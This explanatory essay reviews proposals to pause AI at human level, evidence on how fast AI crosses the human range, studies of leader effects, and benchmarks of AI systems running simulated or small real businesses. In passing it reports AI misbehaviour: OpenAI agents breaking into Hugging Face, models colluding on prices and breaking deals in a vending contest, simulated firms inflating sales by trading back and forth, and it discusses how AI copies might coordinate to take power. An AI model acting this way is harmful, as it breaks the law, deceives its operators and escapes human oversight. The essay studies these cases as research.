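Stopping much earlier could also bring large benefits. Semafor argues that current capabilities are enough to drive years of growth, and Kokotajlo thinks that freezing AI at today's level would still change society about as much as the internet did. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who expected 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth from models no bigger than GPT-4. Growth would be slower than in Plan A, but few people would call it a sacrifice. The main reason to wait for human level before stopping is therefore that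 human-level AI could help with safety research.

### Stopping now or later

Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that waiting could make a pause harder to achieve. Human-level systems would be worth so much that companies would be under great pressure to keep improving them. Systems that could speed up safety research could also speed up capability research, and probably by more, because AI tends to be best at tasks with easily measured results. And if one person with a good model could do what once took a team of PhDs, inspectors would have trouble finding secret projects.

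The point about measurable results fits the speed-up METR found at Anthropic on well-specified tasks. Whether an alignment method really works is much harder to specify. But during a pause, a system's ability to do capability research matters only if someone breaks the rules by using it. The argument is therefore strongest against relying on human-level systems for safety research while capability research continues, which is roughly what OpenAI planned in 2023.

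*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* adds that a pause will cost more as AI comes to drive more of economic growth, until stopping AI would be like stopping technology itself. This would be true of switching AI off, but a limit on capability would leave existing systems running. In Plan A, the economy keeps growing extremely fast during the pause. Companies would still lose the chance to get ahead of their rivals, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because it did not want to fall behind. But Dickens also says that people who lose their jobs to AI may demand a pause.

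An agreement between countries would be especially hard to reach. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan depends on joint regulation with China, and Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Checking compliance may be easier. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another.

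But computing power would keep growing during the pause. Kokotajlo expects that if the agreement broke down, developers could race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. Plan A would therefore have countries destroy the data centres built since the agreement. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement worries instead that researchers will find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Others reply that Plan A is meant to slow such discoveries and that most algorithmic progress depends on scale anyway.

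Both problems also affect early pauses, but a developer who cheats during an early pause is further from superintelligence, so others have more time to notice. Early pauses are therefore probably easier to enforce. The case for a later pause depends on whether AI systems become very useful for safety research before they become too dangerous to rely on.

### No single moment of arrival

A limit at human level also requires people to recognise when a system has reached it. In "What are AGI and superintelligence?", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that no single human level exists, because people vary so much and AI systems are strong at some tasks and weak at others.

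In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose a model's horizon for some kind of work is 100 times shorter than its horizon for software. If the shorter horizon doubles every four months, about the recent pace Anthropic has reported, it will take a little over two years to reach the current horizon for software. At 0.6 doublings a year, the pace METR found for Tesla's self-driving system, it will take 11 years. A limit that applied only once a system's weakest ability reached human level could therefore come years too late.

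A few strengths can be enough for a program to beat human experts. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably had worse intuition about positions than their opponents, but compensated by examining far more moves. Go programs that could beat any professional still had weaknesses that amateurs later learned to exploit.

A system can also be dangerous while it is still worse than people at some tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside safety experts believed the episode might have crossed the Critical threshold in OpenAI's safety rules. That judgment did not require the model involved, an internal research prototype, to be as good as people at everything.

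These cases favour limiting particular abilities, such as hacking or automating AI research, over limiting AI to human level in general. But it is hard to choose which abilities to limit. Chess has fixed rules and one way to win, so programmers could see that deep search was enough. Nobody has a comparable account of which abilities would let an AI system overpower a government or a company.

### Strategic ability

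One suggestion is to watch for the abilities of successful leaders. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* defines a strategically superhuman agent as one that is better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen: predicting what people and groups will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and making plans that run for years and adapting them as things change. An agent with these skills could be weak at other tasks, such as solving a Rubik's Cube with robot hands, and pay people to do them.

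The essay claims that AI agents won't pose existential risks until they are at least strategically human-level, and that the risks will probably follow soon afterwards. This gives a human-leader benchmark a new purpose. A system that matched good leaders would be a warning, and perhaps a reason to stop development, whatever it scored in mathematics. But the claim covers only agents that pursue their own ends, and a model could help a terrorist design a virus without needing to build a coalition.

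Commenters on the essay found the definition hard to make precise. If "the best groups of humans" may use AI themselves, each better assistant raises the threshold, much as it would under Altman and Brockman's limit "relative to people". The author accepts a moving threshold and thinks people might in principle stay ahead of AI this way, but expects AI systems to be able to copy many of the human groups' improvements.

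This definition also depends on a model's resources. A model that is brilliant at strategy but confined to a laptop with no money isn't strategically superhuman, because it can't do much. With $10 billion, the same model might be. Counting resources is a reasonable way to think about danger, but it makes the standard awkward as a limit on development, because a laboratory testing a model's skills before release can't also test the position it will later hold in the world.

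### How wide is the human range?

If development did not pause at human level, the length of that stage would depend partly on how much people differ in ability. On one view, the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, so a steadily improving AI would pass through the whole human range very quickly. *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* describes how its author found this view convincing, then came across evidence against it from AI Impacts.

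AI Impacts estimated how long machines took to progress from a beginner's level to that of the best people in several fields.

| Field | Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | More than 30 |
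| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | 20 |
| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Several of these dates are debatable. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 2006, when a program's rating of 2902 passed Kasparov's 2851. It doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov because winning one match doesn't show that a player is stronger overall. The starting date comes from an unsourced chart. In draughts, the program Chinook became champion because Marion Tinsley withdrew due to illness after six draws. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) calls its data somewhat unreliable.

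The other estimates also have limits. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) establishes only that programs had passed beginners by 1987, so the true period may be longer. The period in Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) ends with a victory over a professional ranked about 13th on that year's circuit, not the champion. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes the progress as taking about ten years, although the dates given are twenty years apart. AI performance in that field also began just below expert level, so the estimate doesn't measure the range from beginner to expert.

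The three-year figure for ImageNet may be the least reliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its untrained level from five people, whose scores ranged from 74 to 89 per cent, and its trained level from the better of two annotators. Few people practise sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so nobody knows how good a person could become with dedicated practice.

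The long periods for games partly reflect training, since a Go professional has thousands more hours of practice than a beginner, as well as more talent. Go programs had reached the level of strong amateurs by about 2011 and took roughly six more years to reach the level of the best player. Those six years are more relevant to a pause at expert level than the time programs took to progress from beginner level.

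Chess ratings allow a similar estimate. From 1957 to 2006, the best program's rating rose by an average of about 43 points a year. At that pace, it would take about 15 years to get from 2200, roughly where professional play begins, to Kasparov's rating. Programs then kept improving at about the same pace, gaining another 656 points by 2020, so reaching the best human's level seems to have neither slowed nor sped up their progress.

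### Faster crossings

Recent benchmark scores have risen much faster. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions rose from 0.5 per cent at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in early September. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of that tier.

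These rises don't mean that AI now crosses the human range in months, because designers build such benchmarks from tasks that current systems fail, which makes the first scores low. An ARC-AGI-3 score also doesn't rank a system among people. Because the benchmark squares a system's efficiency, a system that finished every level could score 62.7 per cent by using 26 per cent more actions than the median successful player. Another system could get the same score by matching that player's efficiency on 63 per cent of the levels and failing the rest. Neither result shows how long AI would take to go from the median player's performance to the best player's.

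But the decades in the table are probably a poor guide as well. Small groups wrote most of the early game programs, on computers far weaker than today's, whereas companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. In a single skill, AI systems may now take a few years or less to go from the level of an ordinary professional to that of the best person. Passing through the human range in every skill should take longer, because systems reach that range at different times in different skills.

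Second Thoughts' GPT-4-era essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicts a long stage just above the human range. It defines intermediate superintelligence as the point at which AI begins to modestly exceed human capability on almost all economically meaningful tasks. During this stage, people could practise managing systems smarter than themselves, and might get warnings serious enough to prompt action but not too serious to recover from.

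The essay predicts that the stage will last years, if not decades, because intelligence isn't the only thing that limits AI research. A cleverer researcher still has to wait for chips and for experiments to finish, and a million Einsteins would spend much of their time on routine work. Extra intelligence might also help less and less with very hard problems. METR found no major bottlenecks at Anthropic, which is weak evidence against the essay's prediction. A stage that long would give people time to work on safety without a pause, but they would need a pause if the stage would otherwise last only months.

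### Limiting combinations instead

Aguirre would limit AI systems according to how they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, regardless of when AI reaches human level. He thinks systems that are high in all three pose the greatest danger, and would allow developers to build systems that lack at least one. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, while a program that answers difficult questions in every science but takes no action lacks autonomy. He would also allow general systems that perform at a typical professional's level, under careful management. He would prohibit full AGI, which he defines as matching or exceeding top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, until developers could guarantee control over it.

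Enforcement would begin with liability. The developers of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had taken reasonable care, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A company could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was safe enough. Licences would follow, with stricter conditions for more capable systems.

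To prevent superintelligence, Aguirre adds caps on computing power, initially 10²⁷ operations in total for any model and 10²⁰ operations per second when it runs. Such caps are easy to state and check, but they go out of date, so regulators would have to keep lowering them. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, after five years developers could do within the original cap what would once have required almost 100 times as much computing.

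Autonomy is probably the weakest barrier. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A company could license a model as a passive adviser, and a customer could then connect it to a program that carries out its advice. The liability rules would have to cover that customer too, but Aguirre would apply them to those who create and host models, not to end users.

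He argues that people would lose surprisingly little by stopping short of AGI, because human physicists and doctors with powerful tools could make most of the same discoveries, though he admits some cures would come later. His approach would also rule out the billion autonomous expert researchers that Kokotajlo's hopes for alignment depend on. People would have to do that research themselves with narrower or more passive tools, and Kokotajlo doubts humans working alone could finish it in a decade.

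## What research on human leaders can anchor

A human-leader benchmark makes sense only if some people reliably lead better than others and testers can tell who they are. Researchers study this by measuring the leader effect, the part of a group's results due to who leads it. They have found leader effects in countries and in small groups solving puzzles, but they still disagree about companies.

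### Do leaders change results?

A country's growth may change from one president to the next for reasons unrelated to either of them. Growth also affects who leads, since American voters tend to re-elect presidents during booms, and coups are rarer where growth is high. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided these problems by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. Of the 1,108 national leaders they recorded between 1945 and 2000, 77 died this way, and the growth data were good enough to study 57 of those deaths.

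For each death, they compared average growth in income per person over the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. On average, growth neither rose nor fell, presumably because some leaders had been better than their successors and others worse. But the variance of the changes, a measure of how spread out they were, was 31 per cent higher than the ordinary ups and downs of those economies would produce.

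That extra spread shows how much leaders matter. In the model that Jones and Olken use:

variance of the change in growth = 2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the usual year-to-year variation in a country's growth, T is the number of years on each side of the death, and ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. The unknown is θ, the extra growth from a leader one standard deviation better than average. (In a bell curve, about one person in six is at least that good.) With σ at 6 percentage points and T at 5 years, the first term is 14.4. The second term is 31 per cent of that, or about 4.5, so θ is about 1.5 if the quality of successive leaders is uncorrelated. Jones and Olken report 1.47 percentage points a year, which would make a country about 15 per cent richer after a decade than it would otherwise have been.

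The effect was larger for autocrats, at 2.1 points, and strongest in autocracies without political parties. In Mozambique, an extreme case, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in 1986. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies, perhaps because parliaments and courts limit what one person can do. But a party may also replace a dead leader with somebody very similar. In that case ρ is close to 1, the second term nearly disappears, and the method can't detect even a powerful leader's influence.

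We can know that leaders matter without knowing which ones are good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual national leaders contributed to growth and found that few of the contributions were statistically significant. The figures from Jones and Olken suggest that growth is too noisy. Over five years, chance alone moves a country's average growth by about 2.7 points in either direction (6 divided by the square root of 5), nearly twice the effect of a leader one standard deviation above average. Leaders would need about 17 years in office before the differences between them were as large as the noise. We therefore can't use growth to identify the median head of government and set a benchmark at that level.

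Companies look like an easier case, because there are thousands of them and they publish accounts every year. Researchers usually take a company's return on assets, which is its profit as a share of what it owns, and remove the variation associated with the year, the industry and the company. They attribute any remaining difference between one chief executive's years and another's to the chief executive. Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that much of this effect is chance. He first measured it at 17.7 per cent of the variation in returns. When he replaced every return with a random number and repeated the analysis, chief executives still seemed to explain 13.3 per cent of the variation.

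Random numbers have this effect because most chief executives serve for only a few years. The average of five random numbers rarely equals the expected value, so some executives look talented and others hopeless. The size of this illusory effect is roughly the number of executives beyond the first at each company, divided by the number of yearly results. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, used 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives. The formula predicts an illusory effect of 10.9 per cent for that sample, and they found 11.0 per cent.

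Quigley and Graffin accept that the standard method counts luck as part of chief executives' effect, but they think better statistics can remove this error. One option is to apply a statistical penalty for each executive added to the analysis. Another is to use a multilevel model, which estimates how much executives vary overall instead of calculating a separate effect for each.

| Analysis | CEO effect with real returns | CEO effect with random numbers |
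|---|---|---|
| Fitza, standard method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, standard method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, with penalty | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

The last two rows don't settle the matter, because the random numbers in this test were independent from one year to the next, and luck in business often lasts. If a drug company's best product wins approval in a new chief executive's first year, returns may stay high until the patent expires, and no correction for independent luck will remove that effect. In his reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) argues that with more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of chief executives is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method researchers use.

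Other studies haven't settled the dispute. *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) largely confirmed that another method gives a much larger CEO effect than either of the two that Quigley and Graffin compared. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) introduced a test to separate leadership from chance. It found significant effects for political leaders, particularly outside democracies, but little evidence that chief executives influence their companies' performance. Berry and Fowler also used the test in *How Much Do Coaches Matter*, where they estimated that coaches explain about 20 to 30 per cent of the variation in a sports team's success. Sport may suit the test better because teams play many games under the same rules and everyone agrees on who won.

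The CEO effect measures differences among people who got the job, and boards try to reject candidates who would do it badly. If every chief executive were equally good, the effect would be zero no matter how much the job mattered, so even an effect of zero wouldn't mean that anybody could run a company. A small effect would mean only that swapping one chief executive for another usually changes little. It wouldn't show that a company could safely appoint an AI system that no board had screened in the same way.

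### Are leaders unusually intelligent?

If researchers can't rank leaders by results, they could still set a level at leaders' average score on ability tests. The Swedish army's entrance tests give an idea of that level. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, reproduce average scores for men in several occupations from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The percentiles below are approximate and assume that scores follow a bell curve.

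| Occupation | Average score | Percentile among men | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 66th | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 73rd | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 73rd | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 76th | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 80th | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 82nd | 568 |
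| Economists | 7.0 | 84th | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 88th | 640 |

These leaders scored higher than most men, but not exceptionally high. A level set at the average score of large-company chief executives would be lower than one set at the average doctor's. About one Swedish man in five would reach it, and very few of those men ran a large company. The scores cover only men, and probably date from years before most of the leaders led anything.

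We can also estimate how much weight intelligence could have had in choosing these leaders. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one, or -1 if one falls as the other rises. Its square is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for, which is 25 per cent for a correlation of 0.5 and about 6 per cent for a correlation of 0.25.

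If large companies chose the most suitable man in every thousand, the chosen men would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. If suitability had a correlation of 0.25 with the army's test, their average test score would be 0.25 × 3.4, or 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which matches the actual average for chief executives of large companies. If companies instead chose the top man in every hundred, the correlation would have to be about 0.32, and the test would still account for only 10 per cent of the variation in suitability. On either assumption, most of what gets somebody the job must be something the test doesn't measure, such as experience, ambition, contacts or luck.

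This calculation concerns who becomes a leader, but not who leads well. Intelligence could matter a lot in the job even if boards paid little attention to it. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to put people in charge of similar groups and compare what the groups achieve.

### Can leadership skill be tested?

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead six groups of human followers and six groups of AI followers. About half of the leaders started with the human groups and the rest with the AI groups, and the second session took place a day or two later.

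The groups worked on a "hidden profile", a puzzle in which no member has enough information to find the answer alone. In one puzzle, a leader and three followers had to identify a strange fish and the virus that had infected it, with five possible answers for each. Every member received eight clues, four shared with the whole group and four private. Some clues ruled out an answer, such as a report that the fish lacked the yellow spotted scales of a Yellowfish. Others were true but useless, such as a fact about where Greenfish migrate.

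The leader could write to all three followers, but the followers could write only to the leader. The leader therefore had to ask the right questions, divide the limited time and combine the answers. The leader then gave each option a probability. If the clues left two options equally likely, the best answer was 50 per cent for each, and the score fell as the leader's probabilities moved away from the correct ones.

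A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53 per cent of the problems, while one equally far below average solved 10 per cent and often did little better than guessing. The leader accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in the human groups' scores and 57 per cent in the AI groups' scores. Part of this effect is due to chance, as Fitza found in companies. With 249 leaders and six groups each, random scores would give an effect of about 17 per cent. Correcting for that leaves about 40 per cent for the human groups and 48 per cent for the AI groups, which is still far larger than most estimates for chief executives.

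The experiment could find such a clear effect because each leader led several new groups through puzzles of similar difficulty. Researchers can't do the same with leaders of countries or companies, because they can't give a leader the same task repeatedly with different people.

Weidmann and colleagues also tested whether AI followers could replace human ones in the test. The AI followers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and received instructions similar to those given to the human followers. Leaders' average scores in the two tests correlated at 0.67, so one test accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the other. If we pick two leaders at random, the one who did better with AI followers would also do better with people about 73 per cent of the time, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

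The headline correlation is higher, at 0.81, or 66 per cent of the variation. It estimates how closely the two tests would agree if neither contained measurement error, so it is the right figure for judging whether both draw on the same skill. But an employer using the AI test gets a score that contains errors, so 0.67 is the better guide to how useful that score would be.

Some leaders did well simply because they typed quickly or were good at logic puzzles. The researchers had measured these "hard skills" beforehand, partly by having each participant solve similar puzzles alone. After they adjusted for hard skills, the correlation between the two tests fell to 0.52, or 0.69 after correcting for measurement error, so the test also seems to measure some skill in dealing with followers. Leaders who did well asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their groups and said "we" and "us"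 more often, but didn't write more words.

Leaders who scored higher on fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems), economic decision-making and recognising emotions in faces tended to lead better. Scores for recognising emotions correlated at 0.45 with success in leading people, which accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation. Age, gender, ethnicity and education made no clear difference. Intelligence therefore helped people lead in this experiment, but the puzzles depend on reasoning more than many leaders' jobs do.

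Recognising emotions had a slightly weaker link with success in the test with AI followers than in the test with human followers, and a leader's positive tone clearly helped only with people. Some leaders also said good human followers were better to work with because they filtered information and suggested ways to solve the puzzle. Testing with AI followers is much cheaper, at $23 per participant instead of $114, but it may not capture some of what makes people willing to follow a leader.

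This is the most promising of the studies for a human-leader benchmark because it gives each leader a repeatable score. The median score with human followers could define a level. But the participants weren't a sample of chief executives or ministers, so that level would describe ordinary adults who led a group through a puzzle. Asking for volunteers to lead would make the sample worse, since overconfident people in the experiment were more willing to lead.

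The puzzles also leave out most of a leader's work. They have correct answers, and the followers have no reason to hide a clue, demand a pay rise or leave for a competitor. The leader doesn't choose the goal or live with the result. Weidmann and colleagues say a crucial next step is to check the scores against success in real jobs. The scores could easily fail to predict it, because people who lead well in one place don't always do so in another. Barak and Edelman give the example of Steve Jobs, who succeeded at Apple but not at NeXT, another computer company.

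### Does intelligence bring power?

Partly because of the Swedish scores, Barak and Edelman doubt the prediction that a sufficiently intelligent AI system would take power from humans by being a better strategist than any human leader. They think an AI system's main advantage over people would be processing a lot of information quickly, and they treat IQ as a rough measure of that skill in humans. If that skill were the key to leadership, they argue, chief executives and politicians should come from the top 0.1 per cent of test scores. Since these leaders don't, an AI engineer should have a bigger advantage over human engineers than an AI chief executive would have over human chief executives.

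But a trait can be very useful to leaders even if few leaders have much of it. Almost nobody is in the top 0.1 per cent for intelligence and also has the charm, stamina and luck to run a large company. In the earlier calculation, where suitability correlated at only 0.25 with test scores, a man three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would be about 11 times as likely to be chosen as a man at the mean. Most of the chosen men would still score far below him, because such men are rare.

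The table also fits Barak and Edelman's argument less well than they suggest. They contrast leaders, who set long-term goals, with doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose work has a shorter horizon. But chief executives of large companies score almost the same as lawyers and judges. Among chief executives, average scores rise with company size, although bigger companies presumably need longer plans that involve more people. One commenter on the essay questions the contrast, arguing that scientists can pursue a programme for decades while many executives think about the next quarter.

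Another objection is that human scores can't show what happens beyond the human range. Differences in intelligence between chimpanzees may have little effect on which one leads the group, but we couldn't infer from that how the group would fare against humans. Barak and Edelman reply that people overtook other animals largely by passing on knowledge and working together, and that individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck since humans acquired language. They expect people to keep gaining in this way by using AI. That is possible, but it is a claim about history and technology that the Swedish scores can't support.

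Barak and Edelman's better argument, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that companies and countries are hard to predict, and small errors in what a planner knows can grow until the forecast is worthless. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every month. A planner with information 16 times as accurate could then see only four months further ahead, since 16 is four doublings. Extra intelligence would help, but each additional month of foresight would require doubling the accuracy again. This is why they expect little benefit from a strategy so elaborate that nobody can explain it.

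However, leaders rarely have to commit to a ten-year plan. A system that made slightly better decisions every week, and changed course as soon as something went wrong, could outperform them without long-range foresight. Barak and Edelman respond that human leaders could get the same advantage from AI systems that work only on short-term tasks. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with one run entirely by AI. The human-led company would keep up if its chief executive contributed judgement that the AI systems lacked, or at least didn't slow them down much. But if the AI systems made thousands of decisions a day and had to wait for a person to approve them, the company could fall behind even if that person was an excellent strategist.

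Part of their case is also dated, because they wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model and reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. They argued that the training signal could fade exponentially as tasks got longer. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the task, a system completes 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers have since made models far better at long tasks, as METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview shows. But people judge a chief executive over years, so the newer evidence weakens this argument without refuting it.

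In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a related argument. He questions the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, he says, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are clearly not the most intelligent. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because the American government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, gives him authority.

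Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Citing the economist Garett Jones, Patel says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. The national correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because richer countries can afford better schools and health care, which may raise IQ scores.

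The point about groups also makes AI systems more worrying, because a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model, while a brilliant physicist who wants power has to persuade other people to cooperate. One writer replying to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that such copies could combine a physicist's understanding of technology with a politician's understanding of people, and pursue shared goals in ways that humans couldn't stop. The writer assumes that the copies would share goals and cooperate well, which developers would have to test. Patel doesn't expect humans to stay ahead either. He expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by being better at business, without any single AI system outthinking everyone.

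If Patel is right about authority, a leadership test can't show how much power an AI system will have, because that also depends on who follows its instructions.

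## Testing AI systems in a leader's tasks

*Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that superintelligence would eventually be able to run a major company better than any human chief executive, including himself. This resembles the top level of OpenAI's scale, where AI does the work of an organisation. Altman gave no date for it, though he thought early versions of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and said of the timing, "We could be wrong" (CIOL, 2026). The achievements he cited to journalists that day were in research, so they don't show that a model can run a company. Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* mentions seven of ten research-level mathematics problems and some new results in theoretical physics.

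Taken literally, Altman's claim sets a best-human standard. An AI system would have to outdo the best chief executive alive, and nobody can identify that person while researchers still disagree about how much a leader affects a company's results. A weaker claim could be tested by having AI systems run some companies for several years while experienced people run similar ones. The AI-run companies would have to do better on measures chosen beforehand. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest tests use a simulated company or a very small real one.

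### Simulated companies

In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 models run an invented software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with business customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records and simulated social media. Meanwhile, competitors improve and the economy changes. The model's score is the cash left on day 500, and the run ends early if the company goes bankrupt.

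Each model had three attempts, and only three models ever finished with more money than they started with. In their best attempts, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Fable and Opus each went bankrupt once, and Sol did so twice. A simple program that kept prices fixed and concentrated on a few groups of customers made $15.8 million without using a language model.

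Losing to that program doesn't show that the models manage worse than people. Chen and colleagues tried many settings for the program's rules in the simulator and reported the best, so it had the advantage of being tuned to the simulator. They write that the model faces the same challenges as a human chief executive, but their main results include no human players.

Three attempts are also too few to estimate reliability well. A model that avoids bankruptcy in two attempts out of three could have a true survival rate anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). All the attempts used the same random seed, which fixes much of what happens by chance in the simulated world, so we can't tell how the models would do in a different market.

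The scoring rule also lets a model succeed after losing all its customers. GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420 in its best attempt, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers about halfway through, yet both count among the three successes. Running the business down can make sense when nothing after day 500 affects the score, but few boards would be satisfied with a chief executive who left them with $11.3 million and no customers. The company also has no staff to manage, which removes a large part of the job.

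A different benchmark, also called CEO-Bench, does include colleagues, in the form of conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used it to test five fairly small models on 13 scenarios in which a chief executive moves money between a company's divisions. The best model scored 73.9 overall, and every model did worst at judging how bold to be.

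In this version, a single model simulates the four advisers and makes the decision in one pass, so it never has to persuade anyone. The score depends on whether the plan falls within ranges the researchers consider acceptable, and the simulation doesn't show whether the company would have prospered. Those ranges draw on research linking bold reallocation to company performance, but successful companies may reallocate more because they have more good places to invest. Two of the weaker models got their highest scores on the scenarios meant to be hardest, which makes the difficulty labels doubtful.

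Vending machines have been used as a test for longer. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated machine to stock and run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance varied so much that an average of its best and shortest runs would misrepresent both. In its best run, it worked out that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest, it couldn't stock the machine, announced by email that the business had closed, and then protested about the fees it was still being charged.

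The second version of the test lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, even the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled-human performance, which it puts at roughly $63,000 a year. But that figure is an estimate by Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, not a result people achieved under the conditions the models faced. It assumes a good strategy would make about $206 a day for 302 days.

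Measuring success by profit can also reward conduct that would land a human manager in court. In August 2026 Andon Labs published a test in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) found similar conduct among six AI-run firms in a simulated coffee trade. When the firms had a revenue target, some pairs of rivals sold goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could record the sales.

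Other 2026 benchmarks simulate online stores and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026) reviews them and points out that an agent's final balance is little help in explaining why it succeeded or failed.

In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues, some of them at the University of Cambridge, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with several hundred students and bank executives in a business simulation where each player ran a carmaker. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner because it coped badly with sudden shocks. The experiment included the human comparison that the newer benchmarks lack, although none of the human players ran a real car company.

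### Shops run by models

A real shop has customers who behave in ways no programmer planned. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The second phase introduced newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, and weeks with a loss became rare.

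Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which meant forgoing the revenue entirely. Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused.

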